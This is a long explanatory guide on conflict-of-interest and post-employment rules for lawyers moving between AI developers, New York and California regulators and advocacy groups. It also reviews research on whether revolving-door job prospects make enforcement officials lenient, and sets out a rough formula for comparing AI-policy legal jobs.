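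New York also has a "reverse two-year bar", described in the *Plain Language Guide to the Ethics Laws* from JCOPE, the state's former ethics commission. People who join the state from a private employer must generally stay out of matters directly involving that employer for two years. Federal ethics regulations have a similar one-year rule, but agencies can make exceptions.

Tierney can still do most of DIGIT's work. Rulemaking isn't a "matter" under New York's Rule 1.11, so she can draft a near-miss reporting rule that applies to every developer, including Halden. While drafting it, she can't use Halden's confidential information against the company. It is hard to separate what she learned at Halden from what any expert would know, so she would be wise to note a public source for each important choice.

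Her colleagues at DIGIT can investigate Halden without her. In private practice, one lawyer's conflict usually disqualifies the whole firm (a rule called imputation), but New York exempts government offices. California leaves the question to its courts. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Cobra Solutions* (2006), the state's Supreme Court disqualified the whole city attorney's office from a lawsuit because the city attorney had previously represented the defendant. A developer's former lawyer who expects to lead an enforcement office in California should get advice on this before accepting the job.

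### From DIGIT to an advocacy group

At DIGIT, Tierney writes the near-miss rule, reads confidential summaries from Corso and other developers, and reviews a Corso incident that the office passes to the attorney general. She then starts looking for another job. New York forbids government lawyers to "seek or negotiate" private employment with a party to a matter they are working on, or with that party's lawyers. She would have to hand the incident to a colleague before applying to Corso. She can apply to the advocacy group immediately because it is not a party to any matter she is working on.

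Section 73 of New York's Public Officers Law restricts Tierney for two years after she leaves. The ban, quoted in *The Post Employment Restrictions* (2017), a presentation on the law, covers appearing or practising before her old agency and receiving pay for services in relation to any matter before it. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Public Officers Law*, appearing includes trying to influence the agency's decisions or obtain information that isn't public. In a decision published by FindLaw, a New York court held that the ban on appearing applies "regardless of the subject matter". Tierney may therefore have to avoid the whole Department of Financial Services, not only DIGIT.

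The group therefore can't pay Tierney to write its comments on DIGIT's next proposed rule, even if someone else signs them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Government Contractors Face Key Legal and Ethics Rules* notes that even her name in an email would count as an appearance. She could give the group unpaid help that DIGIT never sees, but she couldn't help with anything the group submits. The statute has narrow exceptions, but DIGIT has no general power to waive it.

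However, this ban covers only her old agency. The attorney general's office is separate, so on her first day at the group Tierney could complain to that office about a new incident that DIGIT isn't handling. She could also ask legislators to strengthen the RAISE Act.

A second ban lasts for life. It covers any "case, proceeding, application or transaction" with which she was directly concerned and in which she personally participated, as another decision on FindLaw explains. It applies before every state agency, so she can't press the attorney general to act on the Corso incident. Unlike Rule 1.11, the statute has no express exception for rulemaking. She should therefore consult the state's ethics commission before lobbying DIGIT about the near-miss rule, even after two years. COELIG's *FAQs Post-Employment Restrictions*, from the present commission, says the bans generally don't apply to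 people who were primarily full-time students while they worked for the state.

Rule 1.11 adds limits on what she can do in court. Without DIGIT's written consent, she can't represent anyone in a matter she handled personally and substantially. She also can't represent a private client against a company if she knows confidential government information about that company that could be used to its material disadvantage in the case. No one can waive this second limit.

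Because of what she read at DIGIT, Tierney can't sue Corso over a failure of its internal monitoring. She could represent parents who blame Corso's public chatbot for their son's suicide, as long as nothing she read is relevant to the case. A DIGIT lawyer who hopes to become an advocate therefore has a reason to volunteer to draft rules and leave the summaries to colleagues.

Other lawyers at the group can bring the cases Tierney can't, but only if the group screens her from those cases. It must tell its staff that she can't take part, stop information from passing between her and the people on the case, give her no share of any fee, and notify DIGIT in writing. Under the bar association's commentary, small firms can do this if they take special care. But if a colleague learns material confidential information from her, later precautions generally won't fix the problem. Screening would be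 difficult in a group with three staff who discuss everything. If Tierney is the group's only lawyer, it will need an outside firm.

Rules for people who leave government vary between governments. The main U.S. federal statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 207. Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, makes some of their later contacts with the government a crime. California's limits are in its Government Code, and the EU's are in the Staff Regulations for its officials.

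| Former employer | Temporary limits | Permanent limits |
|---|---|---|
| New York agency | For two years, no appearing before the agency and no paid work on matters before it | No work before any state agency on matters the person handled |
| US federal agency | For two years, no contact to influence officials on specific cases that were under the person's responsibility in their last year; for one year, senior officials can't lobby their old agency on anything | No contact to influence officials or courts on specific cases the person worked on |
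| California agency | For one year, officials who took part in decisions can't be paid to lobby the agency | No paid work on proceedings in which the person took part |
| European Commission | For two years, staff must declare new jobs, and the Commission can forbid those that conflict with its interests and relate to their last three years' work; senior officials normally can't lobby former colleagues for one year | A duty not to disclose non-public information |

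The federal limits in the table cover only contact with the government. A former FTC lawyer could therefore advise a developer privately on how to answer an FTC subpoena without breaking them. But if the lawyer had worked on the investigation that led to the subpoena, Rule 1.11 would forbid even private advice unless the agency consented.

The European rules are less predictable because the Commission decides case by case. A lawyer leaving the AI Office for a developer should ask the Commission about the move before resigning, since it may attach conditions to the new job.

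### From the advocacy group to Corso

At the group, Tierney runs the parents' lawsuit against Corso for a year. Corso then offers her a job. She tells the parents before discussing it with Corso, because job talks with their opponent would create a conflict of interest. They agree that a colleague should take over the case.

She can't work on the lawsuit for Corso unless the parents consent in writing, and they have no reason to. Her arrival could also disqualify Corso's other in-house lawyers, because the conflict rules treat a company's legal department as a firm. Whether Corso can prevent this by screening her depends on the state.

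Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023), Corso could screen her no matter how large her role had been. It would have to give the parents a written description of its screening procedures and, if they asked, certify its compliance.

New York has recently moved closer to this approach. The New York Law Journal's *Key Amendments to the New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025) explains that the state now permits screening except in lawsuits and similar proceedings where the newly hired lawyer had a substantial role in managing the case or making daily decisions. California has allowed some screening since November 2018, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Ethical Walls Are Not a Panacea for Imputation of Conflicts*. However, the state doesn't allow it for anyone who substantially participated in the matter, whether or not the matter went to court.

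Tierney ran the lawsuit, so screening would fail in both states. Corso would have to leave the case to an outside firm and keep its own lawyers away from it, or postpone Tierney's start date until the case ended. In either state, Corso could probably hire and screen a junior lawyer who had spent a week checking citations. California also considers how much contact the lawyer had with the client and how much confidential information they saw.

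Tierney can do most other work at Corso. The two-year ban on appearing before DIGIT, her old agency, expired while she was at the campaign group, so she can represent Corso before DIGIT on new incidents. She can never represent Corso before a state agency on the incident she reviewed at DIGIT, though Corso's other lawyers can if they screen her from it. If she had gone straight from DIGIT to Corso, she would have had to wait two years to appear before the agency. New York applies the same ban to former officials whether they join a developer or a campaign group.

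She also has to keep the secrets of everyone she used to work for. She can't tell Corso which tests made Halden delay a release, or what the advocacy group plans to demand in its next bill. She could probably lobby against a bill she drafted for the group, because legislation doesn't usually involve specific parties and so isn't a "matter", but her former colleagues would be unlikely to trust her again.

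### Shares and options

Suppose Tierney still owned $600,000 of Halden shares when she joined DIGIT. Under Section 74 of New York's Public Officers Law, state employees should not hold any interest "in substantial conflict" with their duties (Public.Law, *N.Y. Public Officers Law Section 74*). Ruling on Halden's request to report less often would be an obvious problem, because the decision could affect the value of her shares.

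Federal law is more detailed. The U.S. Code's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to work personally and substantially on a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. It also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, and any company with which the employee is discussing a job. An FTC lawyer interviewing at OpenAI must therefore stay out of the FTC's investigation of it. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* explains that an interest disqualifies someone only if there is "a close causal link" between the matter and the effect on the asset. A case against Corso might raise Halden's share price, but that link is usually weaker than it would be in a case against Halden itself.

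Owning shares can restrict a lawyer more than having worked for the company. The federal limits on contact after leaving office mostly concern cases involving specific parties, but § 208 can also cover a regulation aimed at a small group of companies. A federal lawyer who used to work for Halden and has sold all their shares could usually help write a rule for frontier developers, while one who never worked there but whose spouse owns a large stake might have to stay out.

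A lawyer who owns shares in a developer can either recuse themselves from matters that affect it or sell the shares. Recusal works well in an agency that oversees thousands of companies, but DIGIT's most important work concerns only a few large developers. A lawyer who can't work on one of them, or on any rule that affects it, will be much less useful there. 80,000 Hours warns that governments may be concerned about applicants who still have a financial stake in a developer. Selling removes that concern, but Tierney would still owe duties to Halden as a former client.

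A federal employee can sometimes keep the shares and do the work. The official who appointed the employee can give written permission in advance if the interest is small enough that it is unlikely to affect the employee's integrity. Regulations also exempt some minor holdings, but someone who joined a developer early may well own too much to qualify for either.

Selling can take time because private companies often restrict sales of their shares. Many also give departing employees only about 90 days to exercise their options. So before resigning, Tierney should ask DIGIT's ethics officer what she would have to sell, and ask Halden when she could sell it. Federal officials who must sell can apply for a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, but state officials don't get this benefit.

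These ethics laws do not bar an advocate from owning shares in a developer. But a lawyer who sues a company in which they own a large stake has a personal conflict, and few clients would be happy to consent to it.

### The six moves and the order in which to make them

The following table uses New York's rules and omits the general duty of confidentiality, which applies to all six moves.

| Move | Main restriction | Duration | Cure |
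|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to regulator | Matters the lawyer handled for the developer; related matters against it; all matters directly involving it at first | No time limit for the first two; generally two years for the rest | Recusal while colleagues do the work; sale of any shares |
| Developer to advocate | Acting against the developer in the same or a related matter | No time limit, though old information may stop mattering | The developer's written consent; screening may allow colleagues to act |
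| Regulator to developer | Appearing before the old agency or doing paid work on its matters; matters the lawyer handled | Two years; life | Waiting; screening for colleagues |
| Regulator to advocate | The same, plus cases in which confidential government information could hurt a company | Two years; life; as long as the information stays confidential | Waiting; legislative work or complaints to other agencies; screening for colleagues |
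| Advocate to regulator | Cases the lawyer handled for clients; matters directly involving the old employer | No time limit; generally two years | Recusal while colleagues do the work |
| Advocate to developer | Changing sides in the same or a related case | No time limit | The former client's written consent; otherwise an outside firm or a later start date |

The conflict rules are stricter for people leaving government than for people joining it. An advocate who joins DIGIT has to stay out of certain matters while colleagues carry on with them, whereas a DIGIT lawyer who becomes an advocate can't deal with their old agency for two years. The rules therefore can't explain 80,000 Hours' remark that moving from government into advocacy is easier than the reverse.

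Hiring habits are a better explanation. According to 80,000 Hours, advocacy organisations often want people who know from the inside how legislatures work and have been on the other side of meetings about a bill. Relationships with decision-makers also help. An agency may be more hesitant to hire a well-known campaigner, because developers could call its investigations biased even if the lawyer's beliefs created no formal conflict.

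If only the conflict rules mattered, advocacy would be the best place to start, especially a job drafting bills for an advocacy group itself, because the lawyer would have few former clients, no waiting period before joining a developer and no shares to sell. But a lawyer who wants to try all three sides also has to get hired by each, so a government job spent mostly writing rules is probably a better first choice. Its broadest restriction ends after two years, and advocacy groups value the experience.

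Starting at a developer restricts later moves the most, because there are only a few large developers and a lawyer's duties to a former client never expire. The lawyer could still go on to write rules for the whole industry or sue a competitor. Promptly selling any shares in the developer would remove one of the largest obstacles to moving.

The litigator with three offers may already have conflicts from their current law firm. If the firm has represented OpenAI in a case, for example, the litigator should check whether they worked on it or learned anything confidential about it. A lawyer who did neither can generally act against OpenAI after leaving, even in the same case.

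## Whether the revolving door weakens enforcement

Conflict rules can stop a government lawyer from negotiating for a job with a company under investigation, but they can't stop the lawyer from hoping for one, and that hope could affect enforcement long before anyone makes an offer. According to *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026), a federal prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000 a year, while an equity partner at a top law firm earns about $1.9 million. A frontier developer can also offer shares.

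Working for a regulator will reduce risk less if officials go easy on companies that might later hire them. A lawyer who plans to spend a few years at an agency and then join a developer needs to know whether that plan could make them worse at the agency job.

### Two theories of what officials do

Under the "rent-seeking" theory, also called capture, companies and law firms hire former officials for their friendships inside the agency. Officials who want such a job therefore avoid making enemies. Under the "human capital" theory, employers pay for skill, so ambitious officials bring difficult cases and win them.

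The theories make opposite predictions. If officials are seeking favour, those who later leave for private practice should have won smaller penalties and charged fewer executives than colleagues who stayed, and fewer officials should get private jobs during a crackdown. If officials are showing off their skill, those who left should have been tougher than those who stayed, and more officials should get private jobs during a crackdown.

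Toughness of this kind doesn't always serve the public. Officials who profit from their expertise may also favour complicated rules, which make that expertise more valuable. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, similarly proposes that officials expand the market for services they will later sell. A lawyer at DIGIT, New York's AI office, could write a reporting rule so complicated that every developer needed a former DIGIT lawyer to interpret it. The rule would look strict but might not make any model safer.

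### Evidence that officials who leave are tougher

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the SEC, the securities regulator. These lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them later joined private law firms. The study counted enforcement as aggressive if the SEC collected more in damages, referred the case for criminal prosecution or charged the chief executive.

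In cases with damages, the lawyers who left for law firms won more than their colleagues, but they did not differ on the other two measures, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Damages were 28% higher for lawyers whose new firms were at the 75th percentile for this kind of work than for those whose firms were at the median, and the other two outcomes were each about 7% more likely. The firms best able to judge SEC work seem to have hired the most effective lawyers.

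On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when the lawyers who joined these specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when their new firms already employed many former SEC staff. The study also has a major gap, because the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated and decided not to charge. The data therefore wouldn't show if a lawyer had done a future employer the biggest favour possible by dropping a case.

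Bank regulators seem to fit the human capital theory too. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American banking regulators. More of them left for the private sector in periods and states with intense enforcement, which is the opposite of what the rent-seeking theory predicts. Lucca and colleagues admit that the test is somewhat naive. It compares whole groups, so it can't show that the people who left were the strict ones, and banks under pressure may have needed anyone who understood the rules.

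*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) covers the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who had private-sector jobs both before and after running an agency enforced the law more strictly than other heads. They also oversaw more complex rules, as one would expect if officials gain from complexity.

### Evidence that job prospects make officials lenient

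The patent office offers a cleaner test because it assigns applications almost at random to examiners within each technical field. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms.

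Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them. Their approval rates were 6% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were recruiting many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

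In a more recent study of lawyers, Miller and Curry examined 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled cases against 1,588 corporate defendants between 2001 and mid-2025. They counted an outcome as lenient if the prosecutor dropped the case, declined to bring charges, or agreed to forgo or postpone prosecution. Prosecutors who later left for private practice gave companies lenient outcomes about 37% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. Those who left also obtained fines about $28,500 smaller, a trivial sum for a large company. Prosecutors' offices don't assign cases at random, so Miller and Curry don't claim that career plans caused the leniency.

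*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) comes closer to showing causation. The one-year federal ban on lobbying one's old agency applies to officials whose salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). Pay records of 22 million federal employees show that salaries at 33 agencies clustered just below the threshold. Many staff had turned down promotions and pay rises, apparently so that they could lobby their agency soon after leaving.

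The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its staff started to cluster below the pay threshold only in 2014. SEC lawyers who already earned more than that could no longer avoid the ban, and they increased their enforcement work. This is the best evidence that the prospect of a private job weakens enforcement, because it shows lawyers changing their behaviour while still in office. The agencies with the most clustering issued about nine fewer rules than others. That is weaker evidence, since Kalmenovitz and colleagues accept in an earlier draft, *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), that other features of these agencies could explain the difference.

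### What the new employers get

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found little sign that financial firms hired former regulators as a reward for leniency. If firms had done so, fines should have fallen around the time of the hire. But among firms that recruited executives from regulators between 2001 and 2015, enforcement barely changed in the two years before and after the hire. Shive and Forster could see only public enforcement, so they concluded that any trading of favours was "not flagrant".

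Shive and Forster also found that the firms became safer. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility was about 7.5% below its average, and the firm borrowed less. Investors apparently approved, because share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement. A former AI regulator might likewise make a developer more careful. But a bank that takes too much risk can ruin its own shareholders, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so a developer has less reason to want such advice.

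Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied former congressional staff who became lobbyists, using records from 1998 to 2008. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator brought in 24% less revenue, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The fall was immediate and lasting. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy as they had the month before, so their clients must have been paying largely for access. The losses were concentrated among lobbyists whose former bosses had sat on the most powerful committees.

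The study does not examine whether those lobbyists had been lenient or tough in their government jobs. But it suggests that a lawyer who leaves DIGIT to deal with regulators for a developer will be most valuable while former colleagues still work at DIGIT.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is who can see an official's work.

| Officials | Decision studied | Who would notice leniency | Finding |
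|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyers | How hard to press a case already in court | The judge, the press and every firm that defends such cases | Tougher, if they later joined specialist firms |
| Federal prosecutors | Whether to charge a company, make a deal or drop the case | Supervisors, who depend on the prosecutor's account of the facts | More lenient, if they later entered private practice |
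| Patent examiners | Whether to grant a patent | The firm that applied; supervisors mostly approve without checking | More lenient towards future employers |

A trial lawyer who wins a large penalty demonstrates skill to the whole profession. But a patent examiner who refuses an application impresses nobody and annoys the one firm that reads the refusal letter, which carries the examiner's name. Examiners risk almost nothing by being lenient, because supervisors are busy and the agency rewards supervisors for their teams' output.

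The stage of the case also matters. deHaan and colleagues could study only cases that the SEC had already filed, whereas the prosecutors Miller and Curry studied could still decide not to prosecute a company. The biggest difference between prosecutors who left and those who stayed was in agreements not to prosecute. An ambitious lawyer might fight hard in the cases that reach court but be too willing to keep other cases out of court.

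Kalmenovitz and colleagues and deHaan and colleagues could both be right about the SEC, though their findings seem to conflict. Specialist firms may hire the SEC's best litigators, who win more than their colleagues but might have been tougher still if nobody had been likely to hire them. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for ability using education and experience, but these are rough measures of a trial lawyer's skill.

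AI enforcement will include both kinds of work. The California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI resembles the SEC cases, since any law firm can read the complaint and judge the lawyers who wrote it. Much of DIGIT's work is closer to the patent office's. If a DIGIT lawyer lets a developer report on internal risks less often, or agrees that a break-in didn't count as an incident, the developer knows who helped it, but the public doesn't find out about the decision. The risk of leniency is therefore greatest in the confidential decisions that make a job at DIGIT attractive to a safety-minded lawyer.

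### Former officials at AI companies

Both states' AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether officials' job prospects affect enforcement. Campaigners have instead counted the officials AI companies hire. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry on 3 August 2026. Nine days later, the group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counted more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

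The count covers one administration and people in many professions, not only lawyers. It treats chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI as part of the AI industry. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI companies recruit more officials than banks or drug companies do. The Revolving Door Project campaigns to keep these former officials out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, so it has a reason to find as many as it can. But it publishes its method and acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay.

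CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 495 of 6,430 directors and top executives of large listed companies, or 7.7%, had worked in government. This broader sample gives some idea of what is normal, though only for people in those positions. A significant number of the former officials had become chief legal or compliance officers. Few or none came from the FTC, which is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

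Many of the former Biden officials the newsletter describes worked on national security or industrial policy, not enforcement. Katrina Mulligan, once a senior defence official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who worked on the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's business with federal civilian agencies. Neither had the power to fine an AI developer. Their moves are better evidence about how companies win contracts and influence policy than about whether enforcement lawyers hold back.

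Given the lobbying study's findings, the companies seem less likely to have hired these officials just for access, because the officials' former bosses had already left power. The companies may have wanted expertise. They may also have been hoping to benefit from the hires under the next Democratic president, as the Revolving Door Project believes.

OpenAI has also recruited from the Trump administration. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, would join on 6 July to lead a team called Strategic Futures. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between developers, governments and society. Ball had been a White House policy adviser, not an enforcement official.

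Connections in state government could matter more for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer and former chief of staff to Governor Newsom, is OpenAI's vice-president of global policy. Her previous law firm had OpenAI as a client, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* describes three more state policy hires, with ties to both parties, and says that OpenAI has influenced both states' transparency laws.

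Companies will probably make more such hires whatever their motives. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies appoint more former regulators when the rules that apply to them become stricter. Appointments rose by 10% to 29% with a typical large increase in regulation. A developer facing new laws in two states and Europe needs people who understand them, so an increase in these hires is not by itself a sign of corruption.

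### From California's expert panel to Anthropic

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has made the most striking move so far. He was a Stanford law professor and had worked in the White House and federal agencies under three presidents before he joined California's Supreme Court. After more than six years on the court, he left in 2021 to run the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution. He also co-led Newsom's expert panel on AI, whose report informed SB 53.

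In January 2026 Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to the company's board and is meant to hold the company to its public mission. He returned to Stanford the same year. In early August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, according to At the Lectern's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position* (2026). He gave up his seat on the Trust to take the job.

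People who favour such moves can say that Anthropic gained an executive who takes the risks seriously. Cuéllar began organising classes on AI nearly a decade ago, and he helped recommend the kind of transparency that the law now requires of Anthropic. As a former judge, he also knows how a court might read a vague safety promise. In Anthropic's announcement, he argued that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and that there was "no more consequential place" to work on this than Anthropic.

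Sceptics can point out that Cuéllar's job is to lead Anthropic's policy work and its relations with governments around the world. The announcement gives him no role in deciding whether a model is safe to release. On this view, the company has hired someone who helped shape the rules it must follow and whom the officials writing the next ones already know and respect.

There is no public evidence that Cuéllar wrote the report with a job in mind. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, so it is hard to say what a report designed to please the company would have looked like. The research on prosecutors and examiners applies only loosely to Cuéllar, because he was an adviser with no power to penalise anyone.

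Cuéllar's move from the Trust raises a harder problem, because a trustee who might want an executive job at Anthropic has the same mixed motives as an examiner reading an application from a law firm he might want to join. Outsiders also see little of what the trustees do. Cuéllar served for about seven months, and nothing shows that he was lenient, but Anthropic could remove the doubt in future by making trustees wait a year or two before joining the company.

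Outsiders can judge his influence partly by what Anthropic lobbies for. The case that the company gained a safety expert will look stronger if it supports mandatory audits in New York even when they would cost it money, but the sceptics will have been right if it uses his reputation to argue for weaker rules.

### When officials come from industry

People also move from industry into government, where they may bring useful knowledge or too much sympathy for their old colleagues. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Matthew Kubic, Rui Silva and Sara Toynbee on more than 250 accountants, many from the big accounting firms, who reviewed companies' financial statements for the SEC. When a review team included someone who had worked for the company's auditor, it flagged errors 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 32% for other teams.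 Reviewers with these ties also asked fewer questions.

These reviewers had no money at stake. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that the bias appeared without any continuing relationship with the old firm. Toynbee suspects it is unconscious. It was strongest in reviewers' first three to five years at the agency and faded over time, so New York's two-year bar on matters involving a former employer may end too early. The bar also wouldn't cover indirect ties like the ones in this study, and a lawyer who joined DIGIT from a firm that advises several developers could have many of those.

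Among the SEC's trial lawyers, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between those who had come from private law firms and the rest, although they had career histories for fewer lawyers. Visibility may again explain the contrast with reviewers, because a judge and an opponent test a trial lawyer's work, while an error that a reviewer misses may never come to light.

An agency that refused to hire from industry would lose a lot because, as Toynbee points out, people from industry know where the serious risks are. A lawyer who has worked at a developer would know which test logs to ask for and when a summary leaves something out. DIGIT could use that knowledge in training and rulemaking, and pair the lawyer with a colleague from another background to review reports.

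Few enforcement lawyers seem to come from advocacy or leave for it. An article in ProMarket found that none of the SEC enforcement lawyers it identified from 2015 had left for traditional work representing shareholders who sue companies. Only five of those it identified from 2019 had done such work before. If the same happens in AI, officials will regularly hear from former colleagues who defend developers but rarely from any who sue them. An advocate who joins an attorney general's office would bring a perspective it may otherwise lack.

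### Longer bans or closer supervision

Making officials wait longer before they deal with their old agency may do little to reduce leniency. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their data to model how federal officials would respond to policy changes. The model predicts that extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5%, partly because officials could keep their pay below the threshold for the ban. Doubling the chance that lenient officials are caught and reprimanded would halve leniency, but it would also reduce the number of people willing to work in government by 4.1%.

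Recruitment matters because agencies already struggle to keep people. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88% of those who joined a banking regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with only 64% of those who joined two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Losing one experienced lawyer would hurt DIGIT far more than the SEC, even if that lawyer had never favoured a company.

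DIGIT could supervise its lawyers more closely without driving them away. It could ask a second lawyer to approve any decision to close an inquiry, and publish how many requests for less frequent reporting it grants. Lawyers who expect to leave for a developer can also protect their judgement by recording why they closed each inquiry, in enough detail for a sceptical successor to check.

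## Where one more lawyer adds most

An extra lawyer may make more difference at a less important kind of employer than at the kind that matters most for safety. A developer might make the most important decisions but have several good applicants for every legal job, while a state office with less influence might have a post that stays empty for months. A lawyer with several offers needs to ask what would happen at each employer if they turned the job down.

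### A simple estimate

A rough formula for the value of taking a job is:

value = (chance × stakes × difference) + later opportunities − harm

"Chance" is the probability that, over the next three years, an important question, such as whether a developer reports a serious incident, will depend on the work of whoever holds the job. "Stakes" is how much safety improves if the question is decided correctly. "Difference" is how much more likely the lawyer is than the next-best candidate to get the question right. If the lawyer would get it right 70% of the time and the other candidate 50%, the difference is 20 percentage points. "Later opportunities" covers skills and contacts, minus any opportunities the job rules out. "Harm" includes speeding up dangerous development or losing a case that sets a bad precedent.

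All the numbers in the next table are invented. Stakes, later opportunities and harm are in points, an arbitrary unit.

| | Developer | Government | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Stakes | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Difference | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance × stakes × difference | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Later opportunities | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Harm | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

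The example assumes that a company lawyer often influences decisions, but only at one developer, whereas an advocate rarely succeeds but may win a law that covers the whole industry. Government work ranks first in this example. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Developer | Government | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Developer: difference rises from 20% to 40% | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
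| Developer: harm falls from 2 to 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Government: difference falls from 30% to 10% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Government: chance falls from 10% to 5%, perhaps because a court might block the state's law | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Advocacy: chance rises from 4% to 6% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| All three: no later opportunities | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Four of the six changes put a different job first, and one produces a tie. Advocacy ranks first once its chance passes 5%, but nobody can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 6% one. The developer ranks first once the difference there passes 30 percentage points. The formula can't settle the choice, but it can help a lawyer decide what to investigate. A lawyer can often find out more easily whether the next-best candidate would do the job equally well than how much a framework or a statute reduces the risk of catastrophe.

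The formula also treats the jobs as separate, but each depends on the others. An enforcement lawyer can do little with a vague safety framework, and a precise framework matters less if nobody enforces it.

### How many lawyers each side has

In June 2026, Aparna Sridhar's team at Anthropic had about a dozen lawyers. The company's legal department is larger, because other teams handle lawsuits and investigations. Developers also hire outside firms when they need more help.

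California planned to enforce SB 53 with fewer people than Sridhar's team has. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's request for eight positions and $2.2 million at the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads. Some of the eight may not be lawyers. The Office of Emergency Services would get two positions and $618,000. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* includes both requests.

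California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) had earlier estimated that the emergency office's work on the bill might cost a few million dollars a year, while enforcement staff at the Department of Justice might cost only a few hundred thousand at a minimum. In the end, the Department of Justice received more than that minimum for enforcement, and the emergency office, which reads the reports, received much less than estimated.

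Campaign groups are smaller still. Encode had three staff when it worked on SB 53. One more lawyer would increase a team of twelve by 8%, but could double the legal capacity of a group as small as Encode was. The first lawyer in a group probably takes on the most important work, so each additional one is likely to add less.

Government had vacancies at several levels in 2026. In August, New York's DIGIT office was looking for someone to lead its policy work on the RAISE Act, review developers' reports, manage AI experts and brief senior officials (New York State Department of Financial Services, *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, 2026). A second vacancy, *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), offered the same pay.

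In March, the California Department of Justice (2026) advertised for technology lawyers in its Consumer Protection Section. It listed AI among subjects that included student lending and tenants' rights, so a successful applicant might do little work on SB 53.

80,000 Hours has heard that AI advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find great candidates, partly because they have no established fellowship to recruit from. It also says the job market is small. A lawyer may therefore wait months for a suitable opening, but may then be much better than the runner-up. Some advocates also told 80,000 Hours that candidates can overestimate how much technical expertise they need, so limited expertise needn't stop a good drafter or negotiator from applying.

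Employers rarely publish how many people apply for a legal job, but an applicant can ask how long the post has been open and whether the employer would leave it empty if the applicant declined. If so, the lawyer's contribution is almost everything they do in the job, not just how much better they do it than the next candidate would.

### Whether somebody else would do the job anyway

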